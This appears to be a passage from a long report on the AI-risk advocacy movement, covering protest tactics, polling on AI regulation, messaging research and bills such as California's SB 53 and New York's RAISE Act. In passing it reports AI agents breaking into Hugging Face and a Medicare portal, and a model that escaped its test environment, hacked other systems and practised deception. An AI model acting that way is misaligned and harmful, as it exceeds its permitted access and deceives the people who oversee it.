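Evidence from a real protest supports this. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group, so the changes may have had other causes.

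In six earlier experiments, however, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people gave less support to movements whose protests were more extreme. A radical group may therefore lose supporters while gaining some for moderate groups. If the public cannot tell the two apart, the moderates may lose support too.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Most governments would consider PauseAI's demand radical, but its methods are ordinary. It asks protesters to obey the law, and politicians are willing to be seen with it. Iqbal Mohamed, a British member of Parliament, joined its protest at Google DeepMind's offices in the summer of 2025, as Transformer noted. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a promise about safety. If Simpson and his colleagues are right that a group's tactics, not its demands, make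 other groups look moderate, PauseAI should have little of this effect.

Stop AI, based in San Francisco, is the most radical organisation in the movement and believes in civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025 the group said that a member had renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to people who build AI. OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside.

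The hunger strikes of September 2025 do not fit the experiments well, because a hunger striker harms nobody else. Guido Reichstadter, a member of Stop AI, fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and asked the company to stop racing. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet stopped after just over two weeks. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did too.

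The London strikers used an unusually drastic tactic to demand one of the mildest remedies proposed. Their demand was close to an approach Scott Alexander prefers to stopping alone, in which each careful company promises to pause if the others will. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, Hassabis said he thought so. The strike may have had nothing to do with his answer, since he had made sympathetic remarks about slowing down before it.

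Moderates have mostly kept their distance from the protest groups, often because of substantive disagreements rather than embarrassment. PauseAI asks relatively responsible companies to pause alone, which many AI safety researchers do not want. Many also think that their own work reduces the risk whether or not AI slows down, and see no reason to abandon it for campaigning. Other researchers reply that ten organisations with slightly different demands for a pause would be better than one that everybody finds imperfect. Critics of that reply point to the anti-nuclear movement, which they think did more to stop power stations than weapons.

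The radical flank effect is still a conjecture for AI. The experiments were about animals and the climate, causes that most people already know, and they measured attitudes a few minutes after participants finished reading. Nobody knows whether protesters who block a door in San Francisco make a senator see an audit bill as more reasonable. A legislator who has heard of only one group of AI protesters may just as easily assume that everyone who talks about extinction belongs to it.

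### Who counts as an ally

Some radical advocates object to being used as a contrast to more moderate proposals. In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a halt to progress towards artificial general intelligence, criticised responsible scaling policies on the Effective Altruism Forum. These policies are promises to pause under stated conditions, and Anthropic had just adopted one. Leahy and Gabe said Amodei had used it to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The organisation that proposed these policies had described them as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Politicians and investors then told Leahy and Gabe that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

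Leahy and Gabe believed that many of the policies' supporters privately agreed that all such progress should stop, but hid this to seem reasonable. They called this lying and thought it made it harder for everyone else to be honest. Many supporters felt constrained by the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public regards as acceptable. Leahy and Gabe told them, "YOU ARE the Overton window."

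The replies were mostly critical. One commenter compared the policies' supporters to someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it can pass, and said this was dishonest only if they denied preferring $20. An animal advocate said that no movement had made progress by refusing to compromise. Another commenter asked whether most people at the organisations concerned really believed that progress should stop, and worried that Leahy and Gabe would treat honest disagreement as dishonesty.

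Leahy and Gabe had some defenders. One noted that when a Senate committee asked Sam Altman about his worst fears in May 2023, he spoke first about jobs and then, when pressed, about "significant harm to the world", though he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Another commenter raised the radical flank effect and suggested that Leahy and Gabe were themselves a somewhat radical flank. If so, the flank would be useful because of the same contrast that offended them.

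They had singled out Paul Christiano, the researcher behind the policies, for his silence. At almost the same time, he published a post saying that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk more than such policies could. This was what they had asked for, and it suggests that at least one prominent supporter of the moderate remedy considered it second best.

Two years later Tegmark asked people in the same community whether they wanted to race to superintelligence safely or not race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on LessWrong, divided them differently. People working on Plan 1 seek international coordination to stop the race, and people working on Plan 2 try to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Somebody can work on either plan and hope that the other succeeds, as Alexander does.

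The reply's pseudonymous writer, a pessimist about alignment, saw the two plans as out of balance. Far more money goes to Plan 2, so an extra dollar may do more good in Plan 1, even by the estimate of people who expect Plan 2 to matter more. The writer also described a third type of person, who wants to be the first to build superintelligence for the status and then finds reasons why that would be safest. Sincere supporters of Plan 2 often work beside such people. Asking "which side are you on?" might push the sincere supporters closer to the status seekers, when they could have been persuaded to back an international agreement as well.

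Commenters disagreed about how many sincere supporters there were. One thought that people who held neither view honestly had most of the relevant power. Another had discussed the arguments with several people in Plan 2, who understood them but still did not accept some steps, such as the claim that AI would improve too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. A commenter who was unsure who the sincere supporters of Plan 2 were supposed to be pointed out that someone who is not trying to stop the race, and who trusts their own company more than its rivals, has a reason to go faster. The reply had played down this practical conflict.

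Vitalik Buterin made a broader criticism in November 2026, during the dispute over stopping alone. He thinks the Bay Area's AI intellectuals have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. By a large coalition he seems to mean looking for terms that people with other values, and other countries, could accept. A small coalition trusts a few well-meaning companies to get ahead of everyone else. He believes this change underlies both crude American nationalism about AI and Alexander's much gentler case for keeping careful companies ahead. He also has some sympathy for Chinese and other laboratories that publish their models, though many in that circle regard these laboratories as rivals or copyists.

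This may be an accurate description of one group of writers, though Alexander's first choice is still a pause that includes governments. It does not describe the campaigners. In the 18 months before Buterin wrote, Encode and the Future of Life Institute had worked with the Teamsters, Republican governors, Steve Bannon and several churches, a wider range of allies than the field had ever had. But most of those allies are American, and Bannon's supporters are unlikely to want terms that China would accept, so a coalition this broad within the United States can still be small in Buterin's sense.

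## How the public responds to the warnings and the remedies

Most people will never meet an AI risk advocate. They come across the warnings in the news and decide, often quickly, whether to believe them and whether to care. Sociologists say that a message resonates when its audience believes it and cares about it.

Benford and Snow split each half into three parts. A message is credible to the extent that:

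- the group's claims agree with one another and with how the group behaves (consistency)
- people can point to events that look like evidence for it (apparent fit with events)
- the audience respects the speaker's status or knowledge (standing)

It is salient, meaning that it matters to people, to the extent that:

- it involves values at the centre of their lives (centrality)
- it matches what happens to them every day (closeness to daily experience)
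- it fits the stories and assumptions of their culture (cultural fit)

Most of this scheme is hypothesis. When Benford and Snow reviewed the field in 2000, they found little research on consistency and no direct test of how much centrality matters. The scheme also does not cover whether a message is true. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult thought they had good enough evidence that a spacecraft was trailing a comet, and they killed themselves to board the spacecraft. A warning about AI could be popular but false, or true but widely ignored, so polls cannot show how likely a catastrophe is.

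### Warning of a danger while building it

A group loses credibility when its conduct contradicts its message. Benford and Snow give the example of Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group that claimed to practise nonviolent direct action. Its tactics broke with the traditional principles of nonviolence, and a study concluded that this limited its chances of winning wider support. AI companies open themselves to the same criticism whenever they warn about technology they are building.

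In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), an American scholar who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, says he thinks Dario Amodei believes his own warnings but puts his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He adds that every part of the pacing plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise the plan whenever it got in the way.

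Karpf tests this on the proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Somebody would have to pay them, and Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for those jobs, and evaluators on equal pay would depend on funders who had also invested in Anthropic. Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because banks accept supervisors only when governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

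Amodei answered part of this in his November essay. The legislation he outlined would make evaluators compulsory and let officials block a dangerous model, which is more than self-regulation. The essay leaves Karpf's question about salaries open. Anthropic answers the broader charge of inconsistency by arguing that if only the careful companies stopped, the careless ones would carry on. That position is coherent, but consistency in Benford and Snow's sense depends on how things look to the audience, and the defence takes much longer to explain than the accusation.

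Opponents have used the same suspicion as a counterframe, an attempt to discredit a movement's diagnosis or remedy. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Measuring the Machine* records that the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson had already called the 2023 extinction statement "openly regulatory interference".

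Sacks and Karpf share this suspicion, but Sacks uses it to argue against new rules, while Karpf wants governments to write and enforce the rules without the industry's help. The campaign strategist Chris Rose also wants more than Amodei offers. In *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, Rose (2026) agrees with Amodei that development should slow, "only not on his terms", because he reads Amodei's plan as voluntary steps that the companies would control. He wants governments to halt data centre construction, so that nobody has to take the companies' word for a slowdown.

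The American public seems closer to Karpf. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) polled 1,690 adults. Of these, 43% said industry-drafted rules mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said they mainly protect the public. Yet 80% supported giving the federal government the power to block a risky system. So distrust of the companies' motives may lead people to want stricter rules, which is not what Sacks intends.

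### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the 1980s, peace groups invited former members of the defence establishment, including the admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at their rallies and press conferences. Audiences that might dismiss a student protester would listen to someone who had worked in defence. Jacob Coxon had the same kind of standing when he left Anthropic in September 2026. The TechRadar feature *Pacing The Frontier* reports him telling the BBC that unless AI development slowed there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

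He also acted on his warning by giving up his job, which a chief executive can't easily do. This made him more believable but doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Others who knew the same technology and feared the same outcome stayed at Anthropic.

In *The AI Tipping Point*, a TIME article published the following week, Perrigo (2026) credits the resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for some kind of slowdown within days, which fits that account, and Rose writes that Coxon "flipped" the industry's leaders. But Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and more than a thousand employees had asked in July for the means to slow down. Coxon may have influenced the timing of the chief executives' statements more than their views.

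The two governments whose agreement matters most responded badly to the warnings. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, and Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei probably meant his sentence about China to reassure Americans that he was not asking them to give up their lead, but it also made his plan less credible in China, with which he hoped to reach an understanding.

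### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion

Until 2026, advocates who warned about losing control of AI mostly had to argue from theory and laboratory tests. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in June another OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

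Such events look like evidence that companies cannot control their systems, but Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, argues that no rogue AI escaped at Hugging Face. He blames a chain of poor human decisions and wants people to treat AI as engineering, not mythology. Both accounts could be right, because people can decide to run an agent without adequate barriers and the agent can then do something none of them asked for. If the trouble is careless engineering, audits and safety standards might be enough, but an agent that defeats reasonable precautions is a reason to slow down.

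Other critics deny that events support the warnings at all. Andrew Orlowski's spiked article *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (December 2026) mocked the British prime minister for trying to save the world from a "killer AI that doesn't exist". Critics who define the danger as a machine that kills people can still say that no such AI exists, because neither incident killed anyone.

Whether the incidents changed public opinion is hard to establish. A poll can detect a change only if it repeats a question, and the main polls of 2026 asked different questions of different groups:

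- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* surveyed 1,741 registered voters on 5–18 February.
- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The institute campaigns for AI regulation.
- Verasight published its poll of adults on 13 July.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, from 24–28 September.

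The AP-NORC release gives no earlier figure for its question about speed. Even if it did, a rise could not be attributed to any single event, because Coxon's resignation, the chief executives' calls for a slowdown and the news of the Medicare breach all came in the same month. Support for some rules also had little room to grow, since in July 89% of Verasight's respondents wanted companies to disclose their safety tests.

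Most voters in the February poll, taken well before the Medicare breach, favoured rules that put safety first. The incidents did not create the demand for regulation, but they may have made people care about it more. A pollster could test this by telling one of two similar groups about the Hugging Face break-in, then asking both the same questions.

### What people believe and what they want done

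| Topic | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: the speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Labow, September |
| Belief: how AI will change their lives within five years | 70% expect their lives to be somewhat or very different; of these, 43% expect a change for the worse and 25% for the better | Change Research, February |
| Remedy: independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% in favour | Verasight, July |
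| Remedy: federal power to block a risky system | 80% in favour | Verasight, July |
| Remedy: required safeguards, no regulation or a ban | Voters preferred safeguards to either alternative | AI Policy Institute, June |
| Remedy: safety rules, or protecting the American lead over China | Voters preferred the rules | Change Research, February |

The questions about belief do not measure whether people accept the diagnosis that AI risk advocates share. A person can think AI is developing too fast because of deepfakes or electricity bills. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents could call both important. The closest question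 about the danger itself is in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That harm could be anything from a bad medical decision to extinction.

People give clearer answers about remedies, and they mostly favour the moderate ones. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred required safeguards to a ban. The institute also reports that partisan differences were negligible. But AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. So the two parties' voters may agree on safety rules but disagree about how urgent the matter is.

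Staying ahead of China is less popular with the public than its prominence in Washington suggests. Change Research notes that Trump, Ted Cruz and Sacks have all argued that regulation could cost the United States its lead, but voters who weighed that argument directly still chose regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults gave high priority to competing with China, and Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about foreign competition than about human control. Voters might answer differently after a year of advertisements about a Chinese victory.

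British respondents make similar choices. *UK Compass* combined focus groups with a representative survey of 2,774 adults, and people chose safety over economic opportunity in all six of the trade-offs it offered. The trade-offs covered independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital identity and access to health service data. None involved a pause or the loss of control of AI, so the British public may be cautious about AI without having considered the remedies that divide the advocates.

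Neither party has won broad public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither could do a good job on the issue, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% trusted the Republicans. About two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

### How far the answers move with the wording

Early YouGov polls on pausing AI research, which used several wordings, found 58–61% in support and 19–23% against. Other researchers used a more neutral question and estimated 51% in support, 25% against and 20% neutral. The wording changed the level of support by up to ten points, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every version.

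*Measuring the Machine* cites a survey by the research group Rethink of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States, in which 59% supported "the Pause letters". But the paper uses that name for both of the 2023 texts, and only one of them called for a pause. The figure could therefore reflect support for a pause or agreement that AI is dangerous.

The AI Policy Institute tried harder than most pollsters to avoid easy agreement. It presented most of its policy questions as forced choices, stated the strongest objection to each option, and asked several questions in more than one form. Support for oversight held across the versions. That makes the result more convincing than agreement with a simple question about whether companies should disclose their tests, to which hardly anyone would say no. Even so, respondents chose among policies described in a sentence or two. Brad Carson and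 Charlie Bullock both wanted federal safety rules but disagreed about the FRONTIER Act over details that would not fit into a poll question.

People's estimates of the chance of extinction are even less stable, since the results depend heavily on whether they answer in odds or percentages. A poll in which a majority wants rules on AI is fairly solid evidence of public support for them, but a five-point difference between two pollsters' results shows little.

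### Bringing the warnings close to home

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running the interstate day and night. A superintelligence that escapes its makers is much harder to picture because nothing in his working life resembles it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in the story that refers to them. They say public concern rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, and they report that message tests with 1,063 people confirmed this. The argument fits Benford and Snow's idea of closeness to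 daily experience very well. However, the study tested reactions to messages, and a person who reacts strongly to a message may do nothing about it afterwards.

Some campaign researchers have looked for a way to keep the catastrophe in the message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. They were "dial tests", in which participants turn a dial to register approval or dislike while they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends telling the story in this order:

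1. Begin with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Move on to emerging ones, using the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception.
3. End with future catastrophes.

Engagious found that this worked with all four groups. The Hugging Face incident is useful in the middle because it links a familiar worry about technology companies to an unfamiliar one about control. But focus groups are small, and people who approve of a speech in one may forget it within a week.

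Voters have been most active on data centres, the part of AI nearest their homes. Grech (2026) writes in *AI Needs Your Help. So Does Humanity* that dozens of places voted on local measures against data centres in the November midterms, and all but one passed. He also cites an NBC exit poll in which almost a quarter of voters called data centres crucial to their vote. He says they were angry about power bills, water and noise. Earlier in the year, Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in *AI #156 Part 2* that people really hate AI, but "mostly for the wrong reasons". His complaint is reasonable from his point of view, but few movements can choose their supporters' reasons.

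Familiar stories may both help and hurt the warnings. Films and novels have taught people to imagine machines that turn on their makers, so people grasp the idea immediately but also treat it as fiction. With the phrase "killer AI," Orlowski can dismiss the danger without discussing it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative AI minds feel vivid, but notes that nobody has yet established how large this effect is.

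### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics who put AI's present harms first have long said that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text each, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing consistent across topics.

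The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. In June the researchers also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for running many tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few will look true by chance.

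Reading about catastrophe barely changed people's worry about present harms. The main exception was the May experiment, in which readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference very close to significant after the correction (P = 0.051). But in June, with a larger American sample, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily have produced. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results, which show no consistent distraction from present harms.

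Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. They also rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact, which is strange if the catastrophe is human extinction. Many of them probably imagined something much smaller, or did not take the question literally.

Participants read the rewritten headlines only once, two years before the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia. The experiments also do not test the strongest form of the complaint, which is about institutions. The review of anthropomorphism cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms out of view, and it notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is little evidence about funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary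 committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for discrimination by landlords' software.

### Severity, urgency, efficacy and duty

Believing a warning is different from doing something about it, and Benford's study of the disarmament movement was about the second. AI campaigners use all four of the kinds of reason he found activists giving one another:

- Severity: Coxon says that everyone could die.
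- Urgency: he expects this in the immediate future.
- Efficacy, the claim that action can work: Geoffrey Irving argues that one company's pause could persuade others to pause too.
- Propriety, or duty: Vitalik Buterin objects to racing to build dangerous AI even if the good side might win.

In Benford's study, when activists stressed the severity and urgency of the problem, they weakened their own belief that they could succeed and fell back on duty as their reason to act.

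Nobody seems to have followed AI campaigners over a long period and asked whether they still expect to win, as Benford did in his four years among peace activists. There are signs that some do not. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to follow its own plan, and Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz both rank a global pause first but do not expect to get one. Their candor is admirable but unlikely to attract volunteers. The security consultant John Strand, whom TechRadar interviewed, had suspected that calls for a slowdown were purely for show. He came to take the danger seriously and compared it to the start of the atomic arms race, but concluded that the calls had little force while the United States and China kept pushing ahead.

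*Scared stiff*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that activists had numbed many people with "bombing run" speeches, which described what a nuclear weapon would do to the listener's own city. It recommended appealing to anger, love, hope and action instead of fear. Trippenbach and colleagues argue much the same about talk of extinction, though neither they nor the Bulletin article can show that a more hopeful movement would have achieved more.

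A sense of duty without hope of success can also be dangerous. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack in 2026 whose suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. The article argues that burning down a chief executive's house might seem the lesser evil to a young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of violence. One case is not evidence that warnings cause violence, and most people who expect a catastrophe do not become violent. But it is a reason for campaigners to spend at least as much time on what people can lawfully do as on how severe and urgent the danger is.

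### How bluntly to speak, and to whom

Some advocates would prefer not to involve the public much. Katja Grace, who ran the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, disagrees with them in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She wants ordinary people to understand the harms of letting AI development continue unchecked.

Her first disagreement is about regulation. The people around her worry about too much regulation or the wrong kind, and she thinks this worry passes for sophistication. In her view, the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little, and badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down by accident, which she also considers a small harm. Her argument seems right about rules that slow everyone, but it does not address measures that slow only the careful companies, which are the subject of Alexander's objection to stopping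 unilaterally.

Grace also thinks that if the world stopped AI, the halt would be unlikely to last an extremely long time. She compares people who fear such a long halt to somebody on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy argues against a pause because of this fear. Nuclear power is some evidence against Grace's view, since several countries gave it up for decades. But nuclear power was never as attractive as its supporters hoped, and AI may be.

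Her third point is that involving the public is not very dangerous. Others, she writes, treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken", with unpredictable results. The 2026 polls mostly support her. Americans who deeply distrusted AI companies still chose safeguards over a ban, and preferred slowing AI to stopping it. If anything, the public looks too moderate for her purposes. The votes on data centres are better evidence for her opponents, because they show that a worried public may act on its own concerns rather than the advocates'.

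People who agree with Grace about going to the public can still disagree about tone. Nate Soares criticised the employees' July letter for softening the danger, and Connor Leahy and Gabe wanted moderates to say openly that progress should stop. A campaigner who followed Engagious would start with jobs and children and reach catastrophe only at the end. That is not dishonest as long as she reaches it, but many listeners will have made up their minds by then, and some coalition partners will have asked her to leave catastrophe out.

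Whether advocates need to talk about extinction probably depends on the remedy they want. Most voters already support audits and disclosure for other reasons, so advocates of those measures can leave extinction out. But anyone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence eventually has to raise it, since lost jobs and noisy data centres are not reason enough to accept a ban that might last for decades.

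## Which remedies became law or policy

Sociologists have rarely measured whether a clear remedy helps a movement get what it wants. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) found a good deal of work on what movements achieve, but little of it was systematic. The main exception is Daniel Cress and David Snow's 2000 study of fifteen organisations of homeless people in eight American cities.

### Fifteen organisations of homeless people

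Cress and Snow recorded whether each organisation was stable enough to last, used disruptive protests, and had allies on the city council, and whether the city already had an agency for homelessness. They also recorded whether the organisation clearly explained the problem and who was to blame, and whether it clearly explained what to do. They counted four kinds of success: a formal say in decisions, resources such as office space, legal rights, and relief such as housing.

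They compared the organisations using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for the shortest combinations of conditions that go with a success. They found six combinations that went with one or more of the four kinds of success. Benford and Snow report that a clear diagnosis, a clear remedy or both appeared in the most combinations, and that no other condition appeared in more than three.

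The result is suggestive but fragile. Six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations, and fifteen organisations can cover at most fifteen of them. Benford and Snow, one of whom ran the study, write that it hardly settles the matter for movements in general. The study also measured how clear each organisation was, not whether the organisations in a city wanted the same thing, so a divided movement could do well on this test if each group was clear.

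The homeless organisations asked for things that a city could grant. The clearest remedy proposed by AI risk advocates is probably the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which includes compute limits and chip inspections, and no government has taken it up. A clear demand may help a group win a concession that an authority is able and fairly willing to make, but it may not make the authority more willing to concede something large.

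### California's first bill and its second

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill SB 1047. Its sponsors included Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

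Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

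The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". He then sought advice from a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

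Wiener wrote much of this advice into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It has been in force since January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of training compute | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
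| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general prohibition |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
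| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million for the smallest models it covered, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The larger change was that a company could have violated SB 1047 by releasing a model that was too dangerous, while it violates SB 53 mainly by failing to publish or report required information or to do what it said it would.

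SB 53 turns voluntary promises into legal duties by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to halt on its own, but did not require the company to keep it.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill covered only the largest models, cannot have mattered most to him, since SB 53, which he signed, has the same limit. The companies' attitude had also changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked California to treat companies that signed the European Union's code of practice as compliant. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations still objected. An early draft had required outside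 audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in the last weeks before the vote.

Largely the same coalition of AI risk advocates supported both bills, which differed in how much they required of the companies.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to California's. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

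New York's law remained stricter than California's in one respect, its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. New York has opened registration for developers, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Illinois then went a little further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028. Wiener had tried and failed to restore SB 1047's audit requirement in SB 53, so advocates recovered one of their lost demands in another state within two years. Whether they keep it depends partly on Congress, where the FRONTIER Act would replace some state rules with federal ones.

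### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The companies promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord was "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation.

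Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published some after its AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, had met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

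- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each company will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The promises are still voluntary, so a company that missed every deadline would break no law, and the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Even so, it is this administration's first formal commitment to include outside audits, and the companies are due to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires any audit. Dave Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators could also apply to auditors whom a company chooses and pays.

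### Bills to pause or ban

The strongest demand to reach Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and unilaterally pause advanced AI there until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

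*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would set penalties like those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. People could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building it.

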